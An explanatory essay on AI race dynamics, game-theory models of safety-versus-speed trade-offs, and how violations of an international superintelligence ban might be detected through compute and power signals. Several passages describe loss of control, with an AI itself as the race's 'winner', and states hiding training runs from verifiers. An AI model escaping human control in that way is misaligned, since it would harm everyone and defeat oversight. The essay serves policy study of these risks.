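# AI Arms Races, Prohibition, and Detecting Violations of a Ban

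## What the race is about and what a ban would need

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and each has a reason to go faster because the others are going fast. The US and Chinese governments face similar pressure from each other. Many researchers think this rivalry makes the technology more dangerous than it needs to be. Some of them want to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone builds it.

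The argument for a verified ban has four steps. First, racing raises the danger, because a developer that stops to test its system falls behind. Second, the danger creates a demand for a ban. Third, the ban needs verification, because rivals who distrust each other will accept it only if each can check that the other complies. Fourth, verification would rest largely on indirect signs, such as electricity use and chip purchases, because a cheater will not announce a forbidden project. People dispute all four steps. Judging them takes some knowledge of how a model is built, since that determines which signs a cheater would leave.

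### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, a huge number of examples from across the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the model's weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that work together in a data centre over fast network links.

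Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining. The developer does this in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on examples from one field) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as content filters and web-browsing tools, and release it to customers or use it internally.

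Inference is the computing that chips do each time somebody uses a trained model. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the answers add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that most AI computing already went to inference, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of training to inference of about 1 to 4. Large-scale training and large-scale inference both run on AI chips in big data centres, so a country that keeps its permitted services running under a ban may also keep much of the hardware it would need to break it.

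### Why proposals target training compute

"Compute" is shorthand for computing resources, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Suppose 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. Together they would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

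That paper also sets out the standard case for controlling compute, which rests partly on how much compute matters. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly as computation, data and model size grow. Developers have acted on these laws. The compute used for notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

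Compute is also unusually practical to control. Big clusters need large buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Inspectors can count chips, and their owner can stop other people from using them. Data and algorithms can't be controlled this way because they are so easy to copy; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The supply chain for chips is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory.

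Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about, and it has become a less reliable one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design needs only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. In that case, a developer could stay under a training limit and still get most of the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

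Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", weakens the link further. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads frontier capabilities without directly advancing them, which helps a ban. Ansari considers training thresholds necessary but not sufficient, which seems about right. Compute remains the usual target mainly because the alternatives are much harder to count.

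### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In everyday speech, an arms race is any contest in which each side builds because the other does. Scholars of war often use the term more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) starts from Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of rivalry between them, not domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

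Scharre applied this test to AI and found that AI did not meet it. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He also argues that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. The spending figure is now old, but a newer one might not settle whether AI meets the test, because private firms do most of the investing and Wallace's definition counts only military spending.

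Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", from international relations, to "arms race". In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond. He still thinks the competition can do harm, because armed forces that fear falling behind may field AI systems before testing them properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival's aircraft, so the case is good evidence of how haste affects testing but not of how much haste a rival causes.

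Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, objects to the label "arms race" on other grounds. She wrote in Time in 2023 that a side that gets ahead in a classic arms race can win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even the side that rushes loses. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob.

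AI companies are racing, and say so, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when it is not in their interest. She compares this to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies get one. The other cities' hurry is no evidence about what is inside the horse. This matters to her because people use "it's a race" to excuse putting others at risk and giving up on coordination, and both excuses hold only if the incentives to race are real.

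Grace's logic seems right, though it is less clear how reassuring it is. If every government believed that rushing would ruin it, a ban would need little policing. But a government that trusts its engineers to manage the danger may rush anyway, and its rivals have to plan for that even if the trust is misplaced. "Race" is a fair word for this looser situation, in which rivals speed up because they expect each other to.

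There are two AI races, one between companies and one between states. Companies compete for revenue and market share, and the think tank CEPA notes that the leading ones are not building weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds another motive, the hope of being first to superintelligence. States compete for power and fear for their survival. A Lawfare essay arguing that the contest is misguided describes American and Chinese participants who believe that the winner will rule the world.

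A government can make all the companies on its territory slow down at once. Scharre points to financial regulators, whose "circuit breakers" stop trading when prices move too fast. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so restraint between them has to come from an agreement.

The two races also reinforce each other, since fear of China is a standard argument against slowing American companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) disputes part of that argument, because Chinese developers distil from American models and could steal American algorithms, so a slower American frontier would slow them as well. It is uncertain how much it would slow them.

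### Bans, pauses, caps and pacing

A ban is a lasting prohibition on developing a class of AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of one. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and outlaw research towards superintelligence, but people could still use current AI applications.

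A pause stops work for a time. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* uses as its point of contrast, called for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A lasting ban is harder to verify than a pause because it gives a cheater years to assemble a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall in the meantime, which would make cheating possible for more actors.

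A compute cap sets a maximum, usually on the FLOP used in one training run, and permits everything below it. A ban can use a cap as its working rule. Most thresholds in current law work differently. A company may cross the EU's threshold, but it must then assess risks and report serious incidents.

Pacing is the loosest of these ideas. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In one AI Futures Project proposal, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5 percent for making models more capable. In another, companies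 could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

Those proposals are compulsory, but pacing can also be voluntary. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow their deployments step by step. This would require less of everyone at the start, but it would last only as long as each participant wanted it to.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

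Any rule needs someone to check whether the parties keep it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects what people are using compute for; verification, which establishes that claims of compliance are true; and enforcement, which constrains or penalises a party that does not comply. If a data centre's power line has a meter, for example, reading it is monitoring, confirming that nobody has tampered with it and that the readings fit the declared work is verification, and cutting the power is enforcement.

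Wasil and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, to mean the ability to detect non-compliance, so monitoring is part of it. The broad sense suits a ban better because a rival needs to know whether the other side is cheating. They also say that good verification would provide warning signs early enough to come before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that cheating is very likely to be detected. Current law falls far short of this. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

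### How indirect signs can add up

Banks detect card fraud by looking for unusual patterns of spending. For example, a card might be used to buy a little petrol, then an hour later two laptops in a town its owner has never visited, and then a stack of gift cards at three in the morning. Each purchase could be innocent, but together they are unusual enough for the bank to block the card and ring the customer. The call settles whether a thief has the card, which the pattern alone cannot do. This method can produce false alarms, when the customer really was buying laptops on holiday, and missed detections, when a careful thief spends like the owner.

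Wasil and colleagues describe a larger version, in which American banks file suspicious activity reports with a federal office, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

A single sign of a forbidden training run may have an innocent explanation. A building that draws 30 megawatts day and night might house a forbidden training run or a climate simulation. Ansari writes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives their rate of false alarms. If customs records also showed far more AI chips entering the region than its known data centres could use, there would be fewer innocent explanations, and a request to inspect the building would become reasonable. Wasil and colleagues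 expect a combination of methods to work because one method can cover another's weaknesses, but that holds only if a cheater can't defeat several of them with the same trick.

Violations of a superintelligence ban would be harder to detect than bank fraud in two respects. Banks can tune their systems on a long record of confirmed frauds, but no superintelligence ban has existed, so there are no past violations to learn from. The violator could also be a state that has studied what the verifier looks for.

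Verification must rely more on indirect signs when inspectors have less access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the optimistic view that inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question employees and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a declared site, meaning a data centre that its operator has reported to the verifier. Inspectors would have to find an undeclared site through indirect signs before they could visit it.

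## How competition drives developers to take risks

The case for a ban starts from the claim that racing raises the danger. Most of the support for that claim comes from game theory, which works out what players would do if each followed its own interest and expected the others to do the same. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show when a sensible developer would take a risk it dislikes, but it can't measure how reckless any real company is. The models' results differ, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what happens to a developer that holds back.

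### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish building their AIs.

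A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both teams know both capabilities, and µ and e are both 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.3, it would score 0.5, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. The weaker team would take that gamble because it values losing at zero and would have an almost 10 percent chance of success. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2. The weaker team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The stronger team wins, with an 80 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

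If each team knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team would still win, with a 60 percent risk of disaster. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose a safety level of 0.5. This last case is plausible because researchers may know their budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

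| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row, and so does a higher µ. A high µ means teams differ a lot in skill, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50 percent risk in the first column rises to 80 percent. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With µ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only an unskilled team takes risks, and it is unlikely to beat four others.

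The results of this model depend mostly on the trade-off between safety and speed. If precautions didn't slow teams down, no team would have a reason to skimp on them. Some safety work probably involves no such trade-off, since customers want a product that behaves reliably, but months of testing before a release do slow a team down.

The teams also can't make binding agreements. If they could both commit to complete safety, the team with a capability of 0.8 would still beat the team with 0.6, and there would be no disaster. The stronger team takes the risk only to avoid being overtaken.

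### How many rivals, and how much a lead is worth

In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, any player can cause the disaster. Every player ends up with a working product and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but can also make a disaster more likely. The probability of disaster depends only on the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses, and everybody suffers if it happens.

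A player gains nothing by being more careful than its rivals, because the least careful player sets the level of danger and extra caution only lowers the careful player's chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, and the player that values victory most determines how strict those restrictions can be.

Polborn uses the Manhattan Project to introduce the problem. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the odds of that were below about three in a million. Polborn points out that nobody could have known the odds that precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

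In Polborn's numerical example, each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains only 0.1 from victory. The risk two rivals accept depends on how decisive a technical lead is, which Polborn measures with a parameter α. They accept about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe when α is 3, and about 42 percent when α is 30 and a small lead almost settles the contest. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

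More players make this race safer. With five rivals and α at 3, the risk falls below 5 percent, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four others than one. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case, as long as no one values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that more teams increase the risk. The models differ because the most reckless choice always matters in Polborn's, while a team's recklessness in Armstrong's does harm only if that team wins. Adding teams to Armstrong's model therefore gives each one less reason to expect its own choice to matter.

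It isn't obvious which version fits AI better. A single company's system could plausibly cause a catastrophe without being the first or the best, which favours Polborn. But his result about two rivals depends on a lead being worth something. If α is close to zero, players have little reason to loosen restrictions. He also assumes loosening them costs nothing. If a stronger product needs heavy investment, players may stop well short of maximum recklessness even when α is high.

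### Whether shared ruin deters anyone

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that a big enough catastrophe can stop the race by itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, the other receives a smaller benefit B, and both lose c if either accelerated.

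If both countries make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the result depends on whether c exceeds this gain.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 20. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If c is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival has accelerated will lose the 30 in any case and may as well compete for the prize. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because both sides prefer the same outcome but each needs to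 trust the other to choose it.

The gap between A and B matters as much as c. If the second country could copy the first and gain just as much, accelerating would bring no reward, and even a small c would deter it.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. In the model, the chance of arrival is fixed. If it rose as the technology advanced, the threat would presumably weaken as AGI approached, since there would be less future cooperation to lose.

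Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Two states are each deciding whether to deploy AGI. Suppose it is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. It works safely with probability p, and otherwise it brings a ruin that costs each state D. The state that deploys also pays an investment cost, I. The expected payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys: pV − (1 − p)D − I
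- for the state that waits while its rival deploys: −(1 − p)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. With V at 60, p at 0.5, D at 100 and I at 10, deploying has an expected payoff of −30 and waiting has one of −50. Both are bad, but deploying is better by 20. If ruin is ten times as bad, the payoffs fall to −480 and −500, and the difference is still 20.

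In this example, a state would deploy once V exceeded 20, although deployment would not be worth its risks until V exceeded 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises to 1,020 and the bottom stays at 20. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states deploy against their own interests, without discouraging any state from deploying. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

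The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys immediately with the same odds of ruin. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the expected payoff in the example would be −30 for deploying and 0 for waiting, so waiting would be much better. If the rival took more time and deployed with a 90 percent chance of safety, waiting would have an expected payoff of −10, which is also better than −30. Tan's equations compare payoffs at a single moment and omit the value of waiting to learn more, which he leaves for later work.

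Tan considers rivals with different odds of building a safe system, but mainly the case of a developer that believes it is safer than its competitor. Fear of ruin then gives that developer another reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, and ruin would mean a loss of 1,000, the apparent benefit of going first rises by 100. Tan says the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified competing in roughly this way.

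Tan suggests two ways of closing the suicide region. The first is a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system, which would stop the loss from ruin from cancelling out of each state's decision. To work fully, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice the loss one state would suffer from global ruin, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much collateral. The second is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 100, a share of about 45 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it was worth the risk for both states together. The guarantee would need to be binding, though, and a state that had just gained overwhelming power might not honour it.

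Tan says he disagrees with Abraham and colleagues because they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. This seems right, and it makes the two models more similar than they look. In both, the prospect of shared ruin deters a state only if its own restraint would help prevent that ruin, and Tan assumes it wouldn't.

### When firms might slow down without an agreement

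In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when profit-seeking firms would pace frontier AI development without a government making them. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to do so in September 2026. They assume that restraint makes a difference, and find that greater danger can slow a race.

Two firms each choose a speed of development, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. The threshold represents things like the state of safety research, and neither firm controls it. There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as that firm moves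 further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability grows.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. A firm with a lead may go some distance past the threshold but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind moves at full speed until it draws level.

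Their main result divides the possibilities by the level of risk:

- When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing for good.
- When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so a lot depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose that profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and that safety advances at half of top speed, so that pacing would give growth of 10 percent. The paper's formulas imply that both firms would earn more by pacing if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year. They would then jointly prefer pacing, but that doesn't guarantee that they would do it. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

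Two features of the set-up explain why the result differs so much from Tan's. First, the firm behind adds no risk until it overtakes the leader, so when the leader pauses, the danger stops growing and then falls as safety catches up. Second, no firm wins outright. A firm that is behind keeps earning money and can still respond if its rival speeds up, so the threat of a renewed race can restrain both firms without a contract. That threat would be much weaker if a firm could win permanently by getting far enough ahead.

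Unlike real developers, the firms in this model also know where the safety threshold is. Two companies that underestimated the danger could race even when slowing down would have been in their own interest. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If managers also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### What people do in a race game

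People don't always follow an equilibrium, so some researchers have run race games with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A company also earned more immediately by choosing Unsafe. It received 2.4 units instead of 1 if its rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if its rival chose Unsafe.

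The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and companies that tied split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

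What a player should do depends heavily on the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the average length, a player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival would earn 121.6 units if no setback occurred. Allowing for setbacks, the expected earnings are about 109 units at a maximum risk of 10 percent and about 12 at 90 percent. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each.

Even so, people chose Unsafe about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this as their main comparison before the experiment and had predicted a difference. They also measured people's appetite for risk beforehand with a set of gambles, expecting it to predict their choices, but it didn't.

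The paper's positive findings come from analyses that the researchers planned after seeing these results. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rivals' choices. When a race was level and a player had last chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

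The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players with a bigger lead chose Unsafe less often when both sides had just played Safe, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves did not show the same association. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

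The experiment leaves out two conditions that matter for AI. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The loser was also exempt from the setback, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when one player's failure ruins everyone.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from humans. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. Play also varied much more among people than within a single model. When the researchers sorted the sequences into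 eleven common patterns, the human sequences included all eleven, while nearly all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

These rates do not measure how cautious each model is, because telling a model that its imaginary executive was bold rather than timid raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

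The human experiment is modestly more relevant to real laboratories. It suggests that people copy a rival's risky choices even in a short game for small stakes. But laboratories have many rivals, as well as regulators, reputations and ways of talking to each other. Some signs of haste at real companies fit the models. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Tan points to OpenAI, which in May 2024 disbanded a team working on the safety of future systems after both of the team's leaders resigned. Neither case shows what the company would have done without competitors. Better evidence would be records of which tests a laboratory shortened or dropped, and what its managers knew about their rivals at the time.

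### Whether it helps to see a rival's progress

Verification would let each side watch the other, which could make a race safer or more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If a team knows exactly how close its rival is, it also knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. But knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, because a team with a big lead can see that it has room for precautions. That is why the risk in the middle column of the table falls from 56 to 42 percent. This benefit can disappear or reverse when skill matters more or enmity is higher.

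Those teams choose only once and have no agreement to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the firms keep watching and can respond to each other, and secrecy does harm because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes and the harder pacing is to sustain. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that punishment can't deter a country from accelerating unless others can detect that it has.

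Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race but increase the danger near the end. A leader that can see its rival is years away has time to work on safety. But a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He again proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less frightening.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can encourage a developer to rush, but a limit is possible only if developers can tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. A verifier could try to report compliance while revealing as little as possible about capability. This would reduce the problem Tan describes but not remove it, because a report that a rival has broken the limit would also warn other developers that the rival may be about to win.

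## When rivals would prefer a ban to a race

Many sceptics of a ban grant that everyone would be safer if everyone stopped, but they object that each state would still do better by carrying on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable", because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Whether he is right depends on how each state ranks the possible outcomes, and modest changes in its beliefs can reverse that ranking.

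### Three games the rivals might be playing

A state choosing between racing and holding back faces four outcomes: both states hold back, only it races, only its rival races, or both race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assigns them simple payoffs. Winning with a safe superintelligence brings a gain, and losing to a rival's safe one brings an equal loss. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer ruin. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither races, nothing changes.

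Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and ruin −90. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. The table shows one state's payoffs at different levels of risk.

| Game | Chance of losing control | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| Stag hunt | 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |
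| Chicken | 5% if one races, 20% if both do | 0 | 5 | −14 | −18 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Abraham and colleagues describe. If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get −4.5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 56 percent likely to race.

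In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The essay rules this game out by assuming that the risk is the same whether one state races or both do, but two hurried projects could easily be more dangerous than one. In that case, each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Both then have a reason to insist that they will never stop, which makes it harder to start negotiating.

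Under the essay's assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. If ruin were 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold would be 1 percent. The essay uses this result against Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who claims that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be true only if ruin were no worse than victory is good. Ash argues more convincingly that although a country can answer a nuclear attack with its own weapons, one that has held back can't answer a rival's working superintelligence. Even in a stag hunt, then, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival builds superintelligence.

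*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models behave in such games, associates capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But when the researchers had GPT-5.1 match 604 AI risks to six standard games, it matched each risk to about three on average. Knowing what a dispute is about isn't enough to tell which game it is, because that depends on payoffs that people estimate differently.

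### When a moratorium would be stable

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favours a moratorium. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.

Two states each choose to race or to pause, and each can end up in one of three ways:

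- In a safe win, the state gets superintelligence first and keeps control of it. This is worth 1.
- In a safe loss, its rival does so. This is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- In a catastrophe, someone loses control and both states suffer a cost, C.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins after pausing faces no risk of catastrophe, while one that wins by racing faces a 15 percent risk. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, though they warn that such estimates are very uncertain. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter, σ. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always builds it in the model, so σ works more like a measure of how much luck matters. When σ is 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable rival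 that pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W is 1. A mutual pause is then worth 0.5 to each of two equal states. If C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57, so a state would break the pause. If C is 4, racing alone is worth about 0.2, so the state would keep to the pause.

The paper derives two thresholds for each state. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause:

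- if its rival also pauses, when C ≥ rW(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ 0.85rW(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1

These formulas give the following values. C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is, so a C of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as the win is good.

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
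|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but the leader has an 88% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

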